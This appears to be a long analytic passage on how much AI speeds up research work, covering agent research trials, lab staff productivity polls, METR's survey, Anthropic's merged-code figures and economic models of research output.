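The graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dismissed six approaches within fourteen hours and didn't seriously change direction in the 110 hours that remained before the original deadline. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

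The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the human graders. But the reviewers mixed serious flaws with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A good researcher would have treated some of the objections as a reason to start again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This time the agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days. It chose better data, taken from a real case, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. So the failure wasn't limited to one model or one piece of software.

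Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and it published the reviews so that others could check its interpretation. The set-up may have encouraged weak papers, since the agents had to submit something and could not report failure. These problems seem unlikely to make the difference between a score of 1 or 2 and an acceptance, but how agents would do on more incremental questions remains open.

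Earlier projects got AI-written papers through peer review. Three papers written by AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers cheaply and report only the successes, and because review decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers.

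Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them, but it doesn't seem to have published results yet. More recent work elsewhere has used problems with a clear score. Prime Intellect had agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In one case, thoroughly testing which components could be removed improved the record by about 20 training steps, because some of them had been hurting performance. Agents can evidently keep making progress on such a target, but the contest's organisers chose the target for them.

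### Carrying out experiments and judging them

Across these cases, agents were good at carrying out experiments, such as writing the code, launching the runs and plotting the results. They were much worse at research judgment, such as picking a question, designing a fair comparison, noticing when a result is trivial and deciding when to give up. Novelty seems to hurt agents mainly in judgment, because even a very original experiment needs ordinary code.

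This division is only approximate, since the model in Anthropic's test found real insights and the agents of Kirgis and colleagues proposed sensible hypotheses. Both did worst where they couldn't check their work with a quick measurement. The lack of such checks may also explain why the division persists as models improve. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, reports Karpathy's view that AI improves fastest on tasks with reliably checkable results, because these give a clearer training signal.

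But a senior researcher doesn't have to leave the judgment to an agent. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, nobody was allowed to tell the agent after five hours that it was using the wrong data. A researcher who looked in once a day could have done that in minutes. The test shows what judgment she would still have to supply, but it doesn't measure how much the agent would speed her up.

That uplift depends on how she divides her time. Suppose two researchers each need five hours per experiment by hand. The first spends three hours carrying it out and two on judgment, meaning choosing and interpreting the experiment. The second spends one hour carrying it out and four on judgment. If an agent carries out the experiment instead, each researcher spends 15 minutes giving it instructions. The table shows their uplift on old tasks, with and without an extra hour to check the agent's work.

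| Hours per experiment by hand | No extra checking | One extra hour of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on execution, 2 on judgment | 2.2x | 1.5x |
| 1 on execution, 4 on judgment | 1.2x | 0.95x |

No lab seems to have published how its senior researchers divide their hours, so it is unclear which row describes them better. People who lead teams probably spend most of their time on judgment, since junior colleagues already do much of the execution. AI may then speed up the team more than its leader, who would have more results to judge in the same hours. But many senior people still run their own experiments. Karpathy had tuned networks by hand for two decades, and Anthropic's pre-training team used Claude Code largely to build features for additional experiments.

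The distinction allows a better guess about how much AI speeds up novel work. My earlier example of a researcher who spends half her hours on novel work assumed that AI didn't speed up those hours, which gave an overall speedup of 1.18x. If half of the novel work is execution, and AI halves the time that takes, the overall speedup rises to 1.39x. It would be 1.26x if execution were 20% of the novel work, and 1.55x if it were 80%. The halving is an assumption, but these tests make it more plausible than no effect.

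The value of the time saved depends on what kind of progress labs need. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody outside the labs knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on well-defined measures. If it is mostly steady improvement, agents like Karpathy's could contribute a great deal without good judgment of their own, but researchers would still have to decide which small experiments predict what happens in a large model.

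Researchers' judgment may also depend on having done the execution themselves. Karpathy told Patel that building something from scratch forces people to face what they don't understand, and that he doesn't understand what he can't build. Shen and Tamkin's finding that participants learned less about a new library when AI helped them is consistent with that view. A senior researcher who formed her judgment over years of running experiments loses little by handing them to an agent now. Her junior colleagues may find it harder to develop the same judgment if agents run most of their experiments.

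## What lab staff say about their own speedup

Most claims about how much AI speeds up senior lab researchers are based on polls of lab staff. Their answers rose from about 1.2x in late 2024 to about 4x in April 2026, far more than the trials of experts would suggest. But the respondents and questions differed between polls, so the rise doesn't show how much the speedup itself has grown.

### From 1.2x to 4x

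Between November 2024 and March 2025, the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, surveyed a handful of researchers. They first summarised the answers of four frontier-lab researchers as a speedup of 1.1x to 1.2x. They later listed five answers, including one from a former lab researcher, which ranged from just over 1.05x to 2x, with a median of 1.2x.

The forecasters asked how much AI sped up progress on algorithms, and they treated the answers as estimates for the whole company. A company's speedup should be lower than a personal one, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's rough exponent converts a 1.2x research speedup into a serial labor acceleration of about 1.4x. This conversion is uncertain, because at least two respondents seemed to confuse faster research with more productive researchers.

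Respondents to Anthropic's August 2025 survey reported an average speedup of 1.5x. The survey could not have recorded an answer of 4x because its highest option was a gain of "more than 100%".

Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, to test Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. They spent over two hours using the model on their own work, took notes, and estimated their gain. The median was 100% (2x) and the mean 220% (3.2x). The estimates varied widely, even among heavy users of the same tool. Nine people reported gains below 100%, so the other nine must have averaged at least 340% (4.4x). Most of the group would rather have given up the new model than Claude Code, which suggests that much of the gain came from the software around the model.

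In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6 and deliberately included some in infrastructure and maintenance roles. Their estimates of their own speedup ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152% (2.5x). If only one person answered 700%, the other fifteen averaged about 115%. The mean was lower than in the earlier survey even though the model was newer, probably because Anthropic no longer relied on its heaviest users.

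The same survey shows how much answers can change after a follow-up question. Five of the 16 respondents initially thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months. Some of their other answers didn't fit this, including very low estimates of their own productivity gain. When Anthropic contacted the five, each either had been using an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic doesn't report any similar conversations about the productivity estimates.

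The largest figure comes from April 2026, when Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. METR describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x. A geometric mean gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary average does. For example, answers of 2x and 8x have a geometric mean of 4x and an ordinary average of 5x.

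| Date | Respondents | Model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 to Mar 2025 | 5 current or former lab researchers | Models of the time | Median 1.2x, for progress on algorithms |
| Aug 2025 | 132 Anthropic staff | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Mean 1.5x |
| Late 2025 | 18 Anthropic staff, mostly heavy users | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Feb 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff in varied roles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
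| Apr 2026 | About 130 Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Geometric mean about 4x |

A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean, so the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was at most 2.5x. The reported gain rose by a factor of at least 1.6 in about two months. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, which may explain much of the rise. But the February group was small and Anthropic had picked it for variety, while the results of a Slack poll depend on who chooses to answer.

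Anthropic has also changed how it uses these numbers. For Opus 4.5, a median below 3x was one of two conditions for ruling out that the model could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic set no such limit in advance for Opus 4.6. When the answers for Mythos Preview averaged 4x, it argued that productivity on individual tasks doesn't translate one-for-one into research progress. That argument is reasonable, but it means Anthropic itself doesn't treat 4x as a measure of how much faster its research goes.

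The summaries of Anthropic's later system cards give no new poll figure. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers in AI research and development. In September, it made a similar judgment about Mythos 5.1 and added that the model's ability to speed up internal research was in line with current trends. Without a productivity figure, these statements neither support nor contradict the 4x figure.

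Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. METR lists five earlier surveys of this kind, four by Anthropic and one by METR itself, with none from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic has not published any results broken down by seniority.

### What the 4x might mean

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post on the Mythos Preview poll, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x referred to. Anthropic hadn't published the question or how long people spent answering it. The company said the result was consistent with its own experience of the model, but didn't say whether it believed the figure.

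The 4x figure can be read straightforwardly as a serial labor acceleration, meaning that AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff worked four times as fast. Greenblatt considers this very unlikely. If he believed it, his median forecast for the full automation of coding would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years away.

He guessed that serial labor acceleration was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, but describes both figures as low-confidence and imprecise. He had the impression that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

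These numbers are one outsider's judgment, and the post doesn't derive them from data. The higher figure for research engineering makes sense, since agents have been better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. His impression of what informed employees think is harder to weigh. Employees who follow the debate about uplift probably understand the question better, but they have also read many warnings about overestimating it and may have lowered their answers as a result.

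METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents reported something closer to speed uplift. If so, the 4x figure counts Cadillac tasks at the hours they would have taken without AI.

Anthropic's calculations also fit poorly with the literal reading of its 4x figure. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed, while Greenblatt thinks a serial labor acceleration of roughly 5x would be enough. Either Anthropic has a very different model of how labor affects progress, or its 4x figure measures something weaker than serial labor acceleration.

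### How 4x can be true while output rises much less

Suppose a senior researcher used to work 40 hours a week, half on judgment (choosing, interpreting and discussing experiments) and half on carrying experiments out. AI doesn't help with her judgment, but it makes her three times as fast at execution. It also makes her twelve times as fast at building small tools and dashboards, which she never used to do. With AI, her week looks like this:

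| Work | Hours with AI | Hours the same work would take without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 16 | 16 |
| Carrying out experiments | 16 | 48 |
| New tools and dashboards | 8 | 96 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

If a poll asks how much faster AI makes her, she can truthfully answer 4x. But more than half of the 160 hours come from tools she would never have built by hand. Excluding those tools, the rest of her week's work would have taken 64 hours without AI instead of 32, a speed uplift of 2x.

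The value of her work has risen less. She runs 2.4 times as many experiments as before but spends 0.8 times as long on judgment. If the value of her research is the square root of those two numbers multiplied together, the rule METR used in its example with documents and pull requests, her research is worth 1.39 times as much as before. If the new tools add another 40% of an old week's value, her value uplift is about 1.8x.

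The work she used to do in a week would now take about 27 hours, so uplift on old tasks is only 1.5x. She could therefore report a productivity gain of 1.5x, 1.8x or 4x for the same week, depending on how she understood the question. A poll that doesn't define productivity will collect a mixture of these answers.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran its survey of technical workers from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers.

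METR asked about value in three ways. It asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Finally, it asked what fraction of their work's value they would still have produced without AI. The medians were 1.4x to 2x for value and 3x for speed.

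The answers are less consistent than they should be. Someone who would have produced half the value without AI should also have needed about two months to match last month's work, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected people to ask for more copies than months, because dividing work among several people has costs, but it found no clear sign that they did. Respondents may not have told the questions apart, or may have turned a general feeling about how useful AI is into a number. If careful changes of wording can move the median from 1.4x to 2x, it isn't safe to compare polls whose wording is unknown.

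The gap between speed and value was also smaller than METR expected. It had thought many people would spend time on things like small websites, which would raise their speed uplift a lot but the value of their work very little. Perhaps few people work like that, or perhaps respondents let their impression of speed influence their answers about value.

Respondents estimated that the value gain was 2x in March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3x in March 2025. They predicted 2.5x for March 2027. METR notes that 1.3x is close to the speedup that developers in its first trial believed they had at the time. Those developers were actually slower with AI, so the match gives little reason to trust the 1.3x estimate. If people exaggerate by a similar factor every year, the rise from 1.3x to 2x may still be roughly right even though both levels are too high. This assumes that respondents remember 2025 accurately.

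METR examined the seven people who reported a value gain of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions of what agents could do didn't match its own experience. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that this had raised the quantity of output more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. It could not clearly confirm any of the seven people's reported gains, which is a reason to doubt the highest answers in Anthropic's polls.

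METR also asked what people would pay to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to avoid losing them for that month. This doesn't confirm that AI doubles the value of anyone's work, because METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries, some people offered more than their whole estimated wage, and employers rather than employees receive most of the value.

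### Who answered, and why METR's staff gave lower numbers

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI or held unusual views about it. Around 70% of participants were paid, on average $200. METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses for contradictory or impossible answers.

On average, the respondents had programmed for 12 years but had used AI for programming for only 19 months and agents for seven. Respondents reported larger gains in value if they used AI more, had more experience with it, or used Claude Code or Codex. Practice may make the tools more useful, but people who gain more from AI also have more reason to use it, so the comparison can't show whether the practice or the gains came first.

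METR asked how long people had been programming and what kind of work they did, but it doesn't discuss whether experienced programmers or researchers reported smaller gains. Those results would help show how the speedup varies with expertise, but they would be weak evidence about frontier labs, because academics, PhD students and startup founders do different work. One of the AI 2027 forecasters predicted that people outside the labs would report larger speedups because their research depends less on computing power and sometimes requires less expertise.

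METR offers four explanations for why its own staff gave the lowest estimates of value:

- They know that earlier studies found large gaps between perceived and measured gains, and their answers are more accurate as a result.
- They know about those studies and correct too much.
- They do different tasks from other respondents.
- They are less able to switch to work where AI helps most.

METR leans weakly towards the first. The last seems less likely, since Kwa's examples of web interfaces and viewers show that METR staff take on extra work because AI makes it quick. The sample may also explain part of the difference. METR's staff and their networks answered at a much higher rate than the people METR emailed, so a larger share of those with ordinary opinions in that group took part. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer the emails, the other groups' averages would be too high even if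 every respondent judged their own gain correctly.

The low answers from METR's staff are therefore some evidence that the other answers are inflated, but we can't tell from them by how much. METR's staff have no measurement of their own speedup in 2026 either.

### Whether the reports refute the expert prediction

The average speedup of 4x reported in the Mythos Preview poll is compatible with senior researchers reporting much smaller speedups than their colleagues. No one has published the senior researchers' answers separately. Suppose three in ten respondents were senior and reported 2x, while the others reported 5.4x. The geometric mean would still be 4x.

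Suppose, though, that senior staff did report a speedup of about 4x. If they overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial (about 1.5), their actual speedup would be about 2.7x. For the actual speedup to be only 1.2x, they would have to overestimate by a factor of 3.3, which is possible but much larger than the error METR measured. Reports of 4x would therefore be real evidence against the prediction that AI barely speeds up senior staff, at least on the tasks they now choose to do.

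If Anthropic's poll recorded speed, the answers would be much weaker evidence about value. In METR's survey, the median for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value. If the same relation holds at Anthropic, 4x in speed means about 1.9x to 2.7x in reported value. Dividing again by 1.5 to correct for overestimation gives 1.2x to 1.8x. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x is in this range, although he was estimating a different measure. The agreement doesn't confirm his guess, because both corrections come from other groups and may not apply to lab staff.

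Better models are a good reason to expect larger gains among lab staff than in the trials. The participants in METR's first trial used models more than a year older than Mythos Preview, and among those who returned, the time ratio had fallen by about 31% by late 2025. Skill with the tools probably helps too. Anthropic's staff have used Claude Code since before its public release, and several people in the Opus 4.5 survey ran multiple sessions at once.

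Neither of these makes people better at estimating their own gain. To estimate it, a researcher has to imagine working without AI, which she may not have done for over a year. METR's first participants did nearly half of their tasks without AI during the same months, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Lab staff who use AI every day have even less unassisted work to compare against.

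The imagined comparison can also change as people get out of practice at working without AI. Suppose a task took a researcher ten hours by hand in 2024. It would now take her 12.5 hours by hand, because she rarely works that way, and it takes her five hours with AI. She can correctly say that AI makes her 2.5 times as fast as she would be without it today. But she is only twice as fast as she was in 2024, which is the relevant figure for judging whether research has sped up since then.

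Better polls could solve some of these problems. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may have less reason to exaggerate than people describing their own work. It also suggests a version of its salary question in which some respondents would actually lose their AI tools for a month. If a lab chose those people at random and recorded what they produced, it would have an unaided comparison group. But senior researchers might refuse, as many open-source developers did when METR asked them to give up AI for half of their tasks.

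It would be much easier to find out what senior staff report. In 2025, Anthropic asked its staff about their experience, direct reports and type of role, so its next poll could just repeat those questions and add one about how well people knew the code they worked on that week.

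## Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging code means adding a finished change to the shared codebase. Because this measure counts lines of code, it doesn't depend on what staff believe about their own speed. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026.

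The figure is less exact than it looks. Elsewhere, the same article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would include the first year of the rise. "Typical" is also imprecise, because the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, and a few very prolific people can raise that average. The average includes everyone who merged code in the past year, whether or not they do research.

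Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a post on METR's blog that gives his own opinion, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

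### From code to research output

Kwa treats research as the product of two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. The simplest version is a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI. If they divided their time well, an extra hour of coding was worth as much as an extra hour of their other work. If they spent half their time coding, 1% more code would then have raised output by about 0.5%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

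If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or 2.83. Doing all of one's work twice as fast doubles output in this formula, so the 2.83x is both a value uplift and, if it holds for all staff, a serial labor acceleration.

An eightfold rise in merged code can mean a smaller gain on other measures. For example, if a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 of them on coding, and AI makes her coding eight times as fast, her old week's work would take 22.5 hours, an uplift of 1.78x on old tasks. If she still codes for 20 hours, her new week's work would have taken 180 hours without AI, a speed uplift of 4.5x. That is close to the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll, but the value of her work has risen only 2.83x.

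The rise in research output depends heavily on the share of time spent coding, and senior researchers may code less than their colleagues. The amount of code they produce may also have risen by more or less than the company average. The table shows the rise in research output for eightfold and fourfold rises in code.

| Share of pre-AI time on coding | Code rises eightfold | Code rises fourfold |
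|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23x | 1.15x |
| 25% | 1.68x | 1.41x |
| 50% | 2.83x | 2x |
| 75% | 4.76x | 2.83x |

A senior researcher who used to spend a quarter of her time on coding would be 1.68 times as productive overall, even if AI increased her code as much as everyone else's. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of her work. If AI also made her non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, she would be 2.05 times as productive overall. With the same improvements, someone who used to spend half their time on coding would be 3.22 times as productive.

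### Why the estimate barely depends on substitution

More code may be of little use without more ideas to test, or it may partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs an experiment instead of arguing about what it would show. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If coding takes 1% less time relative to other work, the elasticity is the percentage by which a sensible researcher would increase her code relative to her other work.

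The Cobb-Douglas formula has an elasticity of 1, so faster coding doesn't change how she divides her hours. If the elasticity is below 1, she should spend less time on coding as it gets faster, because other work becomes the bottleneck, and if it is above 1, she should spend more.

Kwa generalises the formula to any elasticity σ. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, research output U and code output M rise by these factors:

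U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8. For each elasticity, the two equations therefore determine both g and U. With β at 0.5, the results are:

| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
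| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The estimate barely changes with the elasticity because two effects offset each other. If the elasticity is low, extra code is worth less, but an eightfold rise implies that coding became extremely fast, which would have freed many hours for other work. A higher elasticity makes extra code worth more, but part of the rise then comes from researchers spending more hours on coding, so the code they write per hour has increased less. At a coding share of 25%, the estimate is just as stable, at 1.60x to 1.68x for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

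This stability is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e squared), which is close to 8. Anthropic later reported in its prospectus that the average engineer's daily contribution was 45 times the 2024 level. For a 45-fold rise in code, the same equations give 3.7x at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7x at 1 and 12.2x at 2. The method can't give a useful estimate for a rise that large unless someone measures the elasticity.

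Kwa also uses the table to rule out low elasticities. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers who had spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code, however fast they wrote it. He thinks that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, so he infers an elasticity of at least 0.5. That inference holds only if researchers now divide their time well, one of the assumptions his critics doubt.

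### Important code and low-stakes code

AI probably doesn't speed up all code equally. In a second version of the model, Kwa separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if AI makes low-stakes code 27 times as fast to write, it makes high-stakes code three times as fast. He also assumes that neither kind can easily replace the other.

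| Low-stakes share of pre-AI coding time | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

The estimate of research output is higher when less of the code is low-stakes, because the total still has to rise eightfold. With little low-stakes code to work on, AI must have sped up everything more. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. A smaller share would require AI to speed up low-stakes code more than 45-fold, and a larger share would leave too little time for the reviews and large experiments that frontier research involves. For someone who spent a quarter of her time on coding, the range of 2.33x to 2.66x falls to 1.53x to 1.63x.

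This split partly resembles the expertise gradient. A senior engineer's most important code is often the system she built and knows best, so both ideas predict small gains there and large gains on side tools. But familiar code can be low-stakes, like a researcher's hundredth plotting script, and unfamiliar code can be high-stakes, like a new hire's first change to the job scheduler. The split depends on how much harm a mistake could do, which determines how carefully people have to check the result. Because Kwa assumed the cube root rather than measuring it, his range is not evidence that the gradient exists at Anthropic.

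Even on high-stakes code, the speedups in Kwa's table are well above anything METR has measured among maintainers. The returning developers in METR's second trial took 0.82 times as long with AI, a speedup of 1.22x. If high-stakes code at Anthropic had the same speedup, and half of coding time used to go to low-stakes code, Kwa's equations would give a research output of 1.92x. But the speedup on low-stakes code would have to be 52x, which is higher than he finds believable. Either AI now helps with high-stakes code far more than it helped those maintainers in late 2025, which is quite possible given the newer models, or much of the additional code is worth less than the old code.

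### Wordy code, code of little use and badly divided time

The new code may be worth less partly because AI can use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had finished pull requests both with and without AI, and found that they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If code at Anthropic became wordier by the same factor, its useful code rose only about 4.4-fold. The model with two kinds of code then gives 1.84x to 2.08x.

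Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, and he has the impression that the newer models are not much wordier. Even if all of the earlier rise was padding, the simple formula would still give 1.79x for the 3.2-fold rise from 2.5 to 8. He concedes that wordiness could get worse as coding speeds up, because people no longer have time to read and trim the code.

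Code that does something new but hardly matters is harder to correct for. METR's Cadillac tasks are the usual example, and Kwa adds redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. His formula already values each extra unit of code less than the one before, but this discount may be too small if people write far more of this kind of code than the formula predicts.

The extra work is sometimes hard to value. According to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes may be valuable, but presumably less valuable than four years of an engineer's usual work, since Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer spend that long on them.

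Estimates of OpenAI's output have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI examined code contributions to OpenAI's Codex. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

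Researchers may also spend more time coding than they should because it is convenient, because company policy encourages it, or because coding with AI is fun. Suppose a researcher moves from 20 hours of coding a week to 30 and cuts her other work from 20 hours to 10. AI then only has to make her coding 5.3 times as fast for her code to rise eightfold. Her research output rises by the square root of 8 × 0.5, or 2x instead of 2.83x. If she had kept her old hours, she would have written less code, but her research output would have risen 2.31x.

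Nate Rush, who co-led METR's first trial, gives these problems more weight than Kwa does. In a comment published with Kwa's post, he agrees that a 2x gain for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. If AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code has very little value, Rush says, real code has risen only about 2.5-fold, "and then the argument falls apart". The simple formula then gives 1.58x, or 1.26x for someone who used to spend a quarter of her time coding. Rush also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

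Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement with data it already has. It could compare old and new code that does the same job, measure how much of the new code is still in use a few months later, and publish separate figures for researchers and product engineers.

### Pull requests at a company that set out to double them

Two studies from outside the labs help check how much more people accomplish when AI raises the volume of code. The first, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

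Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Like Anthropic's eightfold figure, this is a raw before-and-after comparison, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about the size of the increase. When they treated adoption as a single step, the estimated increase ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates were not significant at the usual 5% level.

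Adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for seniors, 39% for staff engineers and 38% for principals, and the differences between these groups were not significant. Managers gained 86%, probably because many had previously written little code. In Kwa's formula, a large rise from such a low base would add little to the value of a manager's work.

The age of the code mattered more. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. This fits the idea that AI helps less in mature systems that rely on undocumented knowledge. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study didn't record how well each developer knew the code. Since Anthropic was founded in 2021, most of its code would count as new by this standard.

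The developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. But wordier code would also make pull requests longer, and lines of code rose about 2.2-fold while the number of pull requests rose about 1.8-fold. He and colleagues say their checks are evidence against gaming the metric but "do not show the value of the added code".

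The total number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review covered 84% by the end. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss any defects not yet found.

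Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest to people or other safeguards. If senior engineers do much of the remaining human review, their colleagues' faster coding gives them more to review, and measuring only the code that senior engineers write would miss this added work.

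### From lines of code to released software

The second study follows output further, to software that people can actually use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from one year earlier, when fewer of them could have been using AI without leaving a trace. For developers who had adopted every generation of tool, including agents that work on their own, the gains shrank at each step towards a finished product:

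| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any.

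If releases at Anthropic rose with code in the same proportion (on a log scale), eight times as much code would mean only about 1.2 times as many releases. This is a pessimistic benchmark, not an estimate for a lab. Many of the developers were only occasionally active, and the averages give a small percentage gain by a busy professional no more weight than a huge one by someone who rarely codes. A release can contain more improvements than the previous one, and new apps need time to find users. The data also cover only public code, and an experiment at a lab can be valuable even if it is never released.

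The study's estimate of substitution challenges Kwa more directly. Demirer and colleagues find that an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human effort at later stages fits the shrinking gains, while Kwa infers at least 0.5. If the elasticity in Kwa's equations were 0.25, an eightfold rise in useful code would require coding to be about 270 times as fast, and researchers would now spend under 2% of their time on it, which nobody believes. If the lower elasticity applies to research, much of the new code must be padding or the result of researchers dividing their time badly, and the true gain is smaller than his model suggests.

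But the study's elasticity concerns the steps from code to release, such as reviewing and packaging, while Kwa's concerns coding and the rest of research. More code could well help a researcher who needs to test many ideas more than it helps someone trying to publish an app. The study is a good reason to doubt Kwa's lower limit, but it doesn't provide a replacement.

### From research labor to AI progress

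Even a correct figure for research labor would overstate how much faster AI improves, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa accounts for this with the exponents from Redwood Research's rough model, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. With compute unchanged, a 2.83x gain in labor speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the speed of research would require a labor gain of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x, which is Kwa's figure.

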